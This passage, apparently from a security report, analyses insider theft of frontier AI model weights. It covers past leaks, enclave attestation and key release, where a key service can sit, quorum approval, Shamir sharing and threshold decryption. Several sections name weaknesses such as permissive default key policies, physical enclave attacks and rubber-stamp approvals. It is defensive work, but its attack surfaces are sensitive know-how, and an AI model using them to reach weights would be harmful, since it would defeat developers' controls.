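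Keeping Google's weights in enclaves would have made no difference to Ding's theft, because he took design documents that engineers have to read to do their jobs. Thiergart points out that the theft happened at Google, which most people regard as a leader in security. The case also shows that keeping records is not enough for monitoring to work. Google's records contained evidence of the theft, but evidently nobody noticed it until there was another reason to look.

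xAI made similar allegations in August 2025, when it sued Xuechen Li, one of its former engineers. The company alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and that he admitted this when xAI confronted him. xAI said it had found the copying in its security logs a few weeks later. These are one side's claims in a civil suit, and public accounts of them describe trade secrets and files about the company's technology, not a copy of the weights of Grok, xAI's model.

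If the allegations are true, enclaves would again have made no difference to the files he took, though they might have limited what else he could have taken. An engineer who can move files to his own storage could try the same with any weights his account can read, although transferring terabytes would be much more conspicuous than transferring documents.

### Leaks of weights by outside recipients

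The weights themselves leaked in the Meta and Mistral cases that RAND cites, but through people the developers had given copies to. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it and agreed to its licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, so Meta learned of the leak when the public did.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) says that weights can leak when a developer first shares them with a select group, such as institutional researchers, and that a larger group makes a leak more likely and its source harder to trace.

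Mistral's case involved fewer recipients. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a strong, unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed, watermarked version of an older Mistral model.

Enclaves could have helped in both cases, but only if Meta and Mistral had distributed their models differently, because a developer's servers can't protect a plaintext file once a recipient has it. Meta could have stopped the leak without special hardware by keeping LLaMA on its own machines and letting researchers send it questions, but the researchers could not then have examined or modified the weights. Mistral might have supplied an encrypted model that would run only in an enclave on the customer's premises, which is much closer to what the industry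 built confidential computing for. The leaks provide little evidence about developers' own employees, but they do show that a count of people with access should include the staff of every outside organisation that holds a copy.

### Contractors and Mythos Preview in 2026

In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key let them use models but not copy them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used it on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

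The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was exposed for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The Next Web reports that nobody took weights or customer data.

An enclave would not have stopped the contractors, because it processes any request that arrives with a valid key. The narrow interface did limit the damage, because the contractors could only query the model and had no copy to keep using once Anthropic cut off their access.

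### Cases that nobody knows about

None of these cases involved an employee secretly copying a frontier model's weights from the developer's own systems. That may never have happened, or it may have happened without being noticed or disclosed. The known cases don't show which is true, because they include only incidents that were discovered. LLaMA and the Mistral model appeared in public, Ding advertised his start-up, and an outsider tipped off Anthropic. Only xAI says it found the copying through its own logs.

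A spy who copied weights for a government would have good reason to avoid such signs. The government could run the model in private, and nothing would appear to be missing because the developer would still have its original file. The known cases therefore do little to narrow the estimates of *p*, but they show that people in trusted technical jobs sometimes take valuable material that their employers allow them to read, as the jury found Ding did.

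## How a key is released only to attested code

An employee who wants to steal weights from a laboratory that uses enclaves needs both the encrypted file and the key that decrypts it. Many people can reach the file, so the protection depends almost entirely on who can get the key. In the earlier, simplified example of the loader, the KMS compared one measurement and sent one key. A working system has two keys and several checks, and most of these additions are there to stop someone who could defeat the simple version.

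### Encrypting a two-terabyte model

When the hypothetical laboratory finishes its model, a program generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts the weights with it. The KMS then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a second key that stays inside the KMS. The laboratory can store the wrapped data key beside the encrypted weights, because neither can be decrypted without the KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this two-key arrangement as the common one. It means the KMS only has to unwrap the 32-byte data key and doesn't have to process the two terabytes of weights.

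The laboratory then has to destroy the plaintext original. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a model trained outside an enclave exists in plaintext before anyone encrypts it, and that a leftover copy may be easier to steal than the encrypted one. If the laboratory forgets to destroy the original, the 20 storage administrators can take it without needing a key from the KMS.

A common cipher for this job is AES-GCM, which hides data and also reveals tampering. It can't encrypt the whole model in one go. AES-GCM works through data in 16-byte blocks and numbers them with a 32-bit counter. From the key, the counter and a nonce (a number that must never repeat under the same key), it produces a stream of random-looking bits and combines them with the data. If the counter ran past its end, the stream would start to repeat. Someone holding two stretches of ciphertext made with the same stream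 could cancel the stream out and learn how the underlying weights differ. The standard therefore allows at most 2^32 − 2 blocks per nonce:

(2^32 − 2) × 16 bytes = 2^36 − 32 bytes ≈ 68.7 GB

Smith (2017), in *RFC Errata*, derives the same figure from the US government's standard for the cipher, in a correction to an internet specification that set the limit one byte too high. Two terabytes divided by 68.7 GB is 29.1, so the laboratory needs at least 30 pieces, each with its own nonce. It would probably choose many more, because the loader should not use a piece until it has checked the whole piece for tampering, and smaller pieces are quicker to check.

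A laboratory that picks nonces at random should also encrypt no more than 2^32 pieces under one key, because two of the nonces might be the same. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough to make such limits a practical concern, especially when a laboratory encrypts many models, or the same model repeatedly, under one key. With one-gigabyte pieces, though, the invented laboratory could encrypt its model about two million times before reaching 2^32 pieces. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, avoids the problem in its KMS by deriving a new key for each encryption. A laboratory is more likely to reach the limit on the size of each piece. If its software ignored that limit, storage administrators could learn something about the weights without any key.

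### The exchange between the enclave and the KMS

Each time the laboratory starts the model on a server, the following happens:

1. The server loads the loader into an enclave, and the processor measures it.
2. The loader generates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave's memory, can decrypt it.
3. The processor signs an attestation containing the measurement, the version of the chip's firmware (its built-in software), whether debugging is on, and the public key.
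4. The loader sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the KMS.
5. The KMS checks the signature, the measurement, the firmware version and the debug status. If any of them is wrong, it refuses.
6. If all four are right, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the loader's public key and sends it back.
7. The loader recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the pieces of the model inside the enclave.

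The fresh public key protects the data key from the server's own administrator. An enclave typically has no network connection, so every message passes through the host, which the administrator controls. If he substituted his own public key, the processor's signature would no longer match. If he replayed an earlier attestation, the KMS would encrypt its reply with the public key in that attestation, and he doesn't have the matching private key. When a request to AWS's KMS includes an attestation from an enclave, the KMS encrypts its reply so that only the private key in that enclave can decrypt it.

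The laboratory chooses which measurements to check before the key is released. According to AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, a release policy can require the hash of the complete enclave image, or only the hash of the kernel (the core of the operating system) and its start-up code. A policy that checked only the kernel and start-up code would accept any program running on them, including one that writes the weights to disc. AWS also logs the measurements, so a reviewer can later see which code requested the key.

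An enclave's debug status needs to be checked before the key is released. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if a system will decrypt weights for an enclave with debugging on, it can probably be made to decrypt them outside an enclave too.

The firmware check rejects genuine chips running outdated firmware, which may have a known flaw that exposes the enclave. This check and the signature check are reliable only if the chip's signing secret has not leaked. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted this secret from one older generation of AMD server chips.

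Attestation also doesn't show where a chip is. An employee could run the approved loader on his own server, where nobody would stop him from tampering with the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organisation sign certificates for the identity numbers of its own chips. Whoever checks an attestation would then compare the chip's number with the certificate. In tests on Intel's enclaves, this added about five milliseconds. A laboratory could make it a fifth check in the KMS, which seems worth the delay.

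Once the loader has the data key, the KMS can't take it back, so tightening the release policy affects only enclaves that start afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS disconnected until the service needs it. That would be easier for a model that runs on a fixed set of machines than for a public service that starts new servers whenever demand rises.

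### Three places to put the KMS

The exchange keeps the key from people who run the servers. Whether it also keeps the key from people who run the KMS depends largely on where the KMS runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it.

The most convenient place to keep the key is the laboratory's own account with the cloud company that hosts the model, because cloud companies already offer key services that can check attestation. The weakness is that the account's administrator can change the key's policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over an administrator's login, finds the encrypted weights in cloud storage, identifies the key that protects them, and edits its policy to let himself decrypt them.

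An employee who already has that login doesn't need to take anything over. Suppose that 5 of the invented laboratory's 60 host and cluster administrators also administer the cloud account. The hardware keeps all 60 out of the enclave's memory, but those 5 can give themselves the key. The earlier count of 65 people, after the laboratory installed enclaves and moved most researchers to permitted interfaces, was based on the assumption that no administrator had both roles. Adding these 5 brings the count to 70.

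If a customer creates a key without writing a policy, AWS supplies one that gives the customer's account full access, including decryption. A laboratory that added a rule for its enclave but left the default in place would leave a second route to the key that requires no attestation. AWS recommends narrower permissions. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the cloud company's own staff could also bypass the policy, because the company has physical and network access to a KMS that it hosts.

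The second option is a KMS on a machine that the laboratory owns, possibly outside the cloud altogether. This takes control of the key's release away from the cloud account's administrators and the cloud company's staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that it eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That is true of an attacker who has seized the cloud account, but not of the laboratory's own key administrators, who now control both the policy and the machine that enforces it. The people who write the KMS also gain power over the weights, and a mistake in their code for validating attestations could cause the KMS to give the key to a malicious enclave.

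In the third option, the KMS runs inside the same enclave as the model. The enclave generates the key and never exports it, so administrators have no separate service to log in to and no policy to edit. Of the three options, only this one removes the key administrators, provided the laboratory gives up every other way of getting the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some enclaves have no permanent storage in which to keep a key. A laboratory can work around this by never switching the enclave off and holding the key in its encrypted memory, but a power cut would then destroy the key and make the encrypted weights useless. A backup key would prevent that loss, but somebody would have to look after it. RAND's fifth and highest security level forbids such backups, so a laboratory that loses the key also loses the data.

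Updating the loader causes a similar difficulty because it changes the loader's measurement. The old enclave then has to check whether the new one is allowed to have the key. Whoever decides which enclaves are allowed has much the same power as a key administrator.

| Where the KMS sits | Who can still get the key | People who can copy the weights (invented) | *P*, with *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
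| Cloud account | Key administrators, cloud-account administrators, the cloud company's staff, people who control the enclave's code | 70, plus the cloud company's staff | 6.8%, without the cloud company's staff |
| Laboratory's own machine | Key administrators, people who write the KMS, people who control the enclave's code | 65, if the key administrators also write the KMS | 6.3% |
| Inside the enclave | People who control the enclave's code | 57 | 5.5% |

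The counts in the table include the 30 researchers who still have plaintext access. *P* barely changes from row to row because the formula uses the same *p* for key administrators as for everyone else. If each key administrator has a *p* of 0.01, as in the earlier example, moving the KMS from the laboratory's own machine into the enclave reduces *P* from 12.8% to 5.5%. The third option is mainly worthwhile for a laboratory that expects spies to target its key administrators.

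### RAND's conditions at the fourth security level

RAND's interviewees agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was important, though in 2024 RAND considered the GPU versions too new for everyday use. RAND's fourth security level requires an enclave that resists physical attack and runs only signed code that the laboratory has specified and audited in advance. The weights must be encrypted with a key that is generated inside the enclave and stored only there.

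The first condition matters because data-centre staff can handle the machines. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks that defeat server enclaves if the attacker has physical access. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, disclosed one of them and put the cost of the hardware at under 50 euros. The other works against Intel's and AMD's enclaves, and SecurityWeek reports that it can also undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), this second attack also requires control of the host's operating system, so a technician would need an administrator's rights or help. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations for it, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. Sakurai suggests relying on machines in well-guarded places, but leaves employers to deal with the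 people who work there. RAND's fourth level requires guards and electronic systems to stop any one or two people from reaching the machines without further approval. Suppose the invented laboratory also has 25 technicians, who were not among the original 500, and none of them can administer a server. To carry out the second attack, a technician would need a partner among the 60 host and cluster administrators. With *p* at 0.001 and independent compromises, the chance that both groups contain a compromised person is about 0.14%. A server administrator with a data-centre pass would need no partner, so the laboratory should keep the two jobs separate.

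RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs had no protection against physical attack. Findings from 2025 suggest that CPU enclaves don't adequately resist such attacks either, so a laboratory has to control physical access to the hardware with locks and guards.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret the second condition as effectively requiring the KMS to be inside the enclave. If they are right, the seven-step exchange falls short of RAND's fourth level even when every check works, because the data key arrives from outside the enclave. Taken literally, the condition is awkward for a service with hundreds of servers, because each enclave would have its own key and need its own encrypted copy of the model. A laboratory could instead run the KMS in a separate enclave, so that the key travels only between enclaves and nobody can read it on the way. This seems to serve the condition's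 purpose, though it may not satisfy the exact wording.

The third condition also limits the code to decrypting the weights, running the model and outputting its response. The code must not be able to output the weights, the key, or anything else that the model did not directly produce. People have to audit the code for this beforehand, because attestation only identifies the code. The condition also excludes most research, since studying a model's internals requires far more than its responses.

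### Who loses access and who keeps it

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for virtual machines divides the work among seven parties, including the model's provider, the operator of the servers and the authority that releases keys, and lists what each one controls. The operator runs the hardware, network and storage but should never have plaintext weights, model keys or decrypted memory. For clusters of servers, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists cluster and node administrators, along with storage, network and support teams, among those the design is meant to shut out. They can still switch machines off or cut the network, which NVIDIA does not claim to prevent.

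NVIDIA wrote this for separate companies, but a laboratory can sort its own staff in the same way. With the KMS on the laboratory's own machine, the invented laboratory's staff would be in the following positions:

| Staff (invented numbers) | Number | What each can reach alone | Can copy the weights alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers on permitted interfaces | 355 | The model's answers and other limited outputs | No |
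| Host and cluster administrators | 60 | Encrypted memory, and messages they cannot open | No |
| Storage administrators | 20 | The encrypted pieces and the wrapped data key | No |
| Data-centre technicians | 25 | The hardware, without control of its operating system | No |
| Researchers with temporary plaintext access | 30 | A readable copy outside the enclave | Yes |
| Authors of enclave code | 15 | The weights, through code that the KMS accepts | Yes |
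| Build staff | 12 | The weights, through the finished program | Yes |
| Key administrators | 8 | The data key, by editing the release policy | Yes |

Storage administrators who cannot read the weights now may be able to later. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can take encrypted weights and wait for a way to decrypt them, such as a later break-in at the KMS or a breakthrough against the cipher. If the laboratory suspected such a theft, changing the KMS's key would not be enough, because the same data key would still decrypt the stolen pieces. The laboratory would have to encrypt the model again with a new data key and destroy every copy of the old one. It therefore has reason to limit who can copy even the encrypted file.

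NVIDIA also lists what its design does not stop:

- a malicious software image supplied by the model's provider
- vulnerable code inside the enclave
- an application that logs users' data
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release
- side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, for example through timing
- physical attack

In a deal between companies, the first of these mainly endangers the customer, because a malicious image could leak the customer's prompts, while the provider has no need to steal its own weights. When a laboratory uses the same design against its own insiders, the people who make the image could use it to take the weights. In the invented laboratory, these are the 15 people who write enclave code and the 12 build staff. NVIDIA's list also includes the administrators of key release, of whom the laboratory has 8. These two items cover all 35 people who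 can copy the weights without having permission to read them. The other 30 are researchers whose plaintext copies are outside the enclave, where NVIDIA's design doesn't apply.

Vulnerable code in the enclave could again increase the number of people able to copy the weights. The server's administrator controls everything that enters the enclave, so he can send the loader malformed data and look for a mistake in how it reads that data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that such a mistake could let an attacker run his own code inside the enclave. The measurement would not reveal this, because the processor measured the loader at startup, before the attack. Until the engineers found and fixed the flaw, any of the 60 host and cluster administrators with the skill to exploit it could copy the weights.

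People outside the laboratory hold some of the remaining power. NVIDIA's scheme includes a software supplier whose code starts the enclave's system and requests attestation, so the supplier's engineers write part of what runs beside the plaintext weights. According to Sakurai, the chip's manufacturer knows either the key that the chip uses to sign attestations or the secret from which the chip derives that key. An employee of the manufacturer with access to either could in principle sign a false attestation for an unprotected machine. The employee would still need the encrypted weights and a connection to the laboratory's KMS, and so would probably need a partner inside the laboratory.

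## Requiring several people to approve a key release

If the invented laboratory keeps its KMS on its own machine, any of its 8 key administrators can edit the release policy and take the data key. The usual remedy is two-party approval, which requires a second person to authorise an action before it takes effect. A quorum extends this by requiring agreement from any *m* of *n* named people. How much this protects the weights depends on what these people approve and on what stops a lone employee from bypassing them.

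### Approving a person, a run or a rule

A laboratory can require each of the 30 researchers who need the plaintext weights to state a purpose and get a colleague's approval for temporary access, which ends after a set time. If each researcher has access for 12 days a year, only about one of them can read the weights on an average day. This helps against an outsider who hijacks a researcher's account, because he will probably have to get a second person to approve a request. It helps less against a researcher who is planning a theft, because she can wait until her work gives her a genuine reason to ask. All 30 researchers therefore still count as people who could steal the weights.

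Approval can instead cover one run of a named workload. Suppose a researcher wants to test the model on 5,000 questions. She submits her test program, and two colleagues read the code and approve releasing the key once, before midnight, to an enclave with that program's measurement. She gets the results but never holds the weights. Her colleagues can judge the code more easily than her intentions, although they could still miss a well-hidden leak.

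The third possibility is for the approvers to agree on a standing rule that any enclave with the loader's measurement may receive the key. Until someone withdraws the rule, any such enclave can receive the key any number of times without further approval.

Developers who serve a model to the public have reason to use standing rules that release the key automatically, rather than have people approve each release. Suppose the laboratory runs its model on 200 servers, and each restarts its enclave twice a day because of crashes, updates and changes in demand. The KMS then releases the key 400 times a day. If two people spent a minute each on every release, that would take more than 13 hours of staff time a day, and servers that restarted at night would sit idle until an approver woke up. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?*, which describes the company's own approval service, warns that the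 service may not suit operations that need immediate execution. People who get 400 requests a day are also unlikely to check any of them carefully.

With a standing rule, the laboratory needs human approval only when the measurement changes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a well-designed loader can run many different models and might not need frequent changes. If the laboratory updates its loader every two weeks, its approvers make 26 decisions a year instead of 146,000, and they can spend an afternoon on each. But each decision matters far more, because if they approve a bad loader, it can take the weights from any server it runs on. The approvers also see only a hash, unless they can connect it to source code that somebody has read.

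### Enforcement by software and by hardware

Workflow software is the simplest way to enforce a quorum. It holds a request as pending, notifies the approvers and carries out the operation once enough of them have agreed. The weak point is whoever administers the software or the approvers' accounts. In February 2026, AWS (2026) changed its approval service to email approvers a six-digit code that they must enter within 10 minutes. The code is meant to stop administrators of the login system from resetting an approver's credentials and voting in that person's place. AWS says that requests by the approval service's administrator also need the team's approval.

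A stronger method relies on a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes a version in which each administrator holds a private control key, created outside Google's cloud. One administrator proposes an operation. The required number of administrators then sign challenges with their control keys, and one of them uploads the signatures. If the signatures are valid, the operation can be run. An attacker who steals only the administrators' passwords can't produce the signatures.

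Changing the number of required approvals, *m*, also has to require a quorum, or one administrator could reduce *m* to one and then act alone. AWS CloudHSM allows a change to *m* only if at least the current *m* administrators approve it.

### Splitting a key with a polynomial

Software and HSMs both check approvals before they use a key that exists in one piece. A laboratory can also split the key itself, so that no single person holds anything useful. The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir. It hides the key *s*, written as a number, in a polynomial:

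*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₘ₋₁*x*^(*m*−1)  (mod *q*)

Here *q* is a prime number larger than any possible key, and "mod *q*" means taking the remainder after dividing by *q*. The laboratory picks the coefficients *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on at random, then destroys its record of them. Person *i* receives the share *f*(*i*). Any *m* points determine a polynomial of this degree, so any *m* people can compute *f*(0), which is *s*. With fewer than *m* points, every value of *s* remains equally possible.

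For a 2-of-3 split, the polynomial is a straight line. Let the key be 11, let *q* be 17, and suppose the random coefficient comes out as 5:

- *f*(1) = 11 + 5 = 16
- *f*(2) = 11 + 10 = 21, which leaves 4
- *f*(3) = 11 + 15 = 26, which leaves 9

Officers 1 and 2 recover the key by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, because 2(*s* + *a*₁) − (*s* + 2*a*₁) = *s*. They get 32 − 4 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. Officer 1 alone knows only that *s* + *a*₁ leaves a remainder of 16. Exactly one coefficient fits each of the 17 possible keys, so she learns nothing about the key from her share.

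Microsoft's Managed HSM service uses Shamir's scheme to protect the "security domain", an encrypted file that contains a backup of the HSM. Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* explains that the customer supplies at least three public keys and chooses how many of the matching private keys are needed to open the file. The example in *az keyvault security-domain*, Microsoft's reference page for the command that sets this up, requires two of three private keys.

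### Reassembly and threshold decryption

When officers reassemble a split key, the whole key exists on some machine, at least briefly. Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)* describes this process for the secrets that unlock one of its HSMs. A separate entry device combines the shares and sends the HSM only the finished secret, so the entry device is what needs protecting. If the invented laboratory reassembled its KMS's key on an ordinary laptop, whoever controlled the laptop could save a copy and use it from then on without the other officers.

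Threshold decryption avoids this, because the officers use their shares without ever joining them. In some public-key ciphers, such as ElGamal, the person decrypting a message takes a number *c* from it and calculates *c*^*s*, where *s* is the private key. With the shares above, officer 1 calculates *c*^16 and officer 2 calculates *c*^4. A third party squares the first result and divides it by the second:

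(*c*^16)² ÷ *c*^4 = *c*^28 = *c*^11

The last step works because the cipher's designer chooses a number system in which exponents wrap around at *q*, here 17, as the shares did. The result is the number the complete key would have produced, but nobody has assembled the key. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work back from *c*^11 to 11, so the officers' help with one message does not unlock the next.

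Anyone who combines the officers' partial results would still learn the data key. The officers should therefore encrypt those results so that only the enclave can decrypt and combine them, which keeps the data key inside the enclave.

Threshold decryption can also be automated with a standing rule. Suppose three teams each run a machine that holds one share, and decryption requires two shares. Each machine independently checks the enclave's attestation and sends its partial result automatically, so servers can restart at any hour. An administrator who changes the rule on his own team's machine gains only one partial result, so he needs an accomplice from another team to reach the threshold. The laboratory must build and maintain three key services instead of one, and if two of them fail, no server can restart.

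### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic argued for two-party control before it had finished building its own. Its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* calls this control necessary for securing advanced AI systems and compares it to a vault that needs two people with two keys. Nobody would have persistent access to critical production systems. An employee who needed access would give a coworker a business reason and receive access for a limited time.

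The post proposes this for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model, which would include the KMS. It says major technology companies already use the pattern widely to defend against insiders and the most advanced attackers, and that even new laboratories without large resources can adopt it. It also suggests that governments could require it in their contracts with AI and cloud companies. Anthropic was still implementing it when the post was written.

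By May 2025, Anthropic had an automated version of this process for its model weights. An employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The physical key makes a stolen password less useful, and requiring a second person makes it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights. The security team also has less to monitor because fewer people have access at any moment. Companies that host Anthropic's models must have their own controls for approving access to the models.

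Anthropic's published description doesn't specify who may act as the second person or how long access lasts. If any coworker can approve access, a thief can choose the most trusting one, and a week's access leaves more time for copying than an hour's. The second person also approves an employee rather than a program, so they can't control what the employee does once access begins. Anthropic relies on other measures for that, including limits on outgoing data.

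### What the cloud companies' quorums cover

The three largest cloud companies all offer some form of approval by several people, but mostly for administration rather than for everyday use of a key:

| Feature | What needs approval | Number of people | Does ordinary decryption need approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Multi-party approval | Certain operations in AWS's backup and payment services | At least 2, from a team of 3 to 20 | No |
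| AWS CloudHSM | Managing users and quorum sizes; wrapping, unwrapping, sharing, altering or signing with a chosen key | Set by the customer | Not on AWS's list |
| Google Cloud Single-tenant Cloud HSM | Managing the HSM and its administrators' control keys | Set by the customer; Google's example is 3 of 5 | No |
| Microsoft Managed HSM | Recovering the HSM from its backup | At least 3 advised, at most 10 | No |
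| Microsoft Privileged Identity Management | Taking on a privileged role | At least 2 approvers advised, to share the work | No |

According to documentation from May 2026, AWS's approval service did not cover KMS, but one of its newer uses is close to what a laboratory needs. In April 2026, AWS began letting customers of its payment service require two or more people to approve the import of a root certificate, even if the person requesting it already has permission (AWS, 2026). A root certificate determines which other keys the system will trust, so people approve changes to what the system trusts, not each payment. A laboratory would want the same protection for changes to the list of trusted measurements.

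CloudHSM comes closest to requiring a quorum for each release, but whether it can depends on how the laboratory's KMS recovers the data key. If the KMS uses the HSM's "unwrap" command, the laboratory can require a quorum for that command, and every server will have to wait for people's approval before starting. If the KMS instead decrypts the wrapped key as ordinary data, AWS's list suggests that no quorum applies. Google states that developers can create keys without the quorum and then use them like any other keys.

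Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management can require approval before someone gets the role that edits a release policy. *Approve or deny requests for Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* describes the procedure. The service can also set start and end dates for the role and require a justification and multifactor authentication. As with Anthropic's control, the approval is for a person. Once a key administrator has the role, she can make any edit it permits, including one she didn't mention in her request.

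None of the five features, as documented, requires several people to approve a particular edit to a release policy. A laboratory could add this requirement itself by programming its KMS to accept a new policy only with valid signatures from three officers. The program that checks the signatures would have to run in an HSM or an enclave, because a key administrator who controlled an ordinary machine could replace the program with one that accepts his signature alone.

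If the invented laboratory properly enforces a quorum on policy changes, its 8 key administrators can no longer take the key alone, and the number of employees who could obtain the plaintext weights falls from 65 to 57. Moving the KMS into the model's own enclave would achieve the same reduction, but the laboratory would then risk losing its key in a power cut. The 30 researchers, 15 enclave developers and 12 build staff still count, because the quorum does little about a researcher's plaintext copy or about malicious code that the officers approve in good faith.

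### Choosing m and n

Raising *m* makes collusion harder, but it also makes it harder to reach enough officers to approve a release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each officer is reachable within an hour 90% of the time and has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, and that officers are independent of each other in both respects.

| Quorum | Chance that enough officers are reachable | Chance that enough officers are compromised |
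|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 81.0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 1 in 1 million |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | about 1 in 20 million |

Requiring approval from three of five officers does better than requiring two of three on both measures, because the larger group has more spare officers and a higher threshold. Requiring all officers to approve is a poor choice, since one illness or lost token stops all changes. The figures for compromise are probably far too optimistic, because officers may share a manager or a login system, and a thief may only need to mislead an honest officer.

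The cloud companies' advice fits this pattern. AWS tells CloudHSM customers to have at least two more officers than *m*, which rules out a two-of-three scheme. For its approval service, AWS recommends a threshold below the size of the team. Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance* sets a minimum of three quorum members, and Google also advises registering at least one spare control key. Microsoft recommends that *m* be at least three, although its example lets two of four people open the backup. It also advises that the holders have separate roles and work in different places, which makes the assumption of independence a little more realistic.

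Google Cloud divides the work differently, with separate permissions for proposing, approving and executing an operation. It advises customers to spread these over at least two people so that nobody has all three. It also warns that no individual should hold enough control keys to make a quorum. Someone who held three tokens could provide three signatures without anyone else's approval.

### Offline keys and the cost of waiting

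Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS for an especially risky model disconnected. When the model needs the key, the laboratory can connect the KMS automatically or by hand. Connecting it by hand gives people some control over when the key is available without requiring them to approve every release.

Suppose the laboratory has a second model that it considers too dangerous to release, and a small team tests it for two hours a week. That model's KMS needs to be online about 1.2% of the time. For the rest of the week, an attacker who has hijacked a key administrator's account can't use it to reach the key. The public model's KMS can hardly ever go offline, because its servers need the key every 3.6 minutes on average.

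The officers' credentials can stay offline in either case. Google recommends physical tokens for them. Microsoft asks that the keys to its security domain be kept on separate storage devices, locked in safes in different places, and forbids storing them on any computer with an internet connection. This would make it hard for a remote attacker to collect a quorum of keys, but also hard for the laboratory to gather one quickly. Microsoft designed this arrangement for disaster recovery, when a day's travel may be acceptable. Tokens that the officers keep with them are more practical for a loader that changes every two weeks.

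Time limits also make approval harder to get. Google's proposals expire after 24 hours, and Microsoft gives approvers 24 hours, which the customer can't extend. A request made on the evening before a holiday may lapse. Teams also lose active approvers as people leave or stop paying attention. AWS classes an approver as inactive after two or more sessions without a response. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test approvals, which let a customer find missing approvers before an emergency.

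Waiting for a quorum is most dangerous just after somebody finds a flaw in the loader. Until the laboratory removes the flawed loader's measurement from the policy, a thief can deliberately start that version and exploit it to reach the weights. The laboratory could therefore require three of five officers to approve adding a measurement but let any one of them withdraw it. A single angry officer could then cause an outage by withdrawing a valid measurement, which would stop the servers from restarting. That risk is probably better than a delay in withdrawing a flawed loader, because the other officers can restore the measurement within hours, but nobody can recall stolen weights.

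## How two-person approval fails in practice

A quorum on policy edits stops the invented laboratory's 8 key administrators from taking the key alone. Suppose the laboratory extends the rule, so that each of the 65 people who could still copy the weights needs a partner's approval for anything that would expose them. If every partner checked properly, a theft would need two compromised people. With *p* at 0.001 and independent compromises, the chance that at least two of the 65 are compromised within a year is:

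1 − 0.999^65 − 65 × 0.001 × 0.999^64 ≈ 0.20%

The two subtracted terms are the chance that nobody is compromised and the chance that exactly one person is. In theory, two-person approval cuts the yearly risk from 6.3% to about 0.2%.

Real approvers don't read every request. If they approve one in ten unread, a lone thief who makes a single request has a one-in-ten chance of success, and the 65 people together add about 0.65% to the risk. That is more than three times what collusion adds. The two would be equal if approvers approved only about 3% of requests unread.

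The balance depends on *p*. Collusion needs two compromised people, so its probability rises roughly with the square of *p*, while the risk from careless approval rises in proportion to *p*:

| *p* | At least two of 65 compromised | Lone insider succeeds, with one request in ten unread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.002% | 0.065% |
| 0.001 | 0.20% | 0.65% |
| 0.01 | 13.8% | 6.3% |

A laboratory that considers its staff trustworthy therefore has all the more reason to worry about careless approval.

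The middle column probably overstates the risk of collusion, because it is calculated as if any two compromised people will find each other, which is plausible mainly when one outsider has recruited or hijacked both. The last column may understate the risk from carelessness, because it covers only one attempt by the thief. If he can make ten requests that look harmless when read, the chance that at least one goes through unread is 65%, and the 0.65% becomes 4.1%, which wipes out most of the benefit the laboratory expected from approval.

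### Approval by habit

Nobody has published figures on how often staff at AI developers approve requests without reading them. Hospitals have studied a similar rule for decades. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient, and researchers have observed these checks on the wards.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. The nurses checked independently, as the policy's designers would have wanted, for 36 of them (1.0%). For 92.5%, the check was "primed": one nurse shared information that could influence the other, for example by announcing the dose she had worked out. The remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none.

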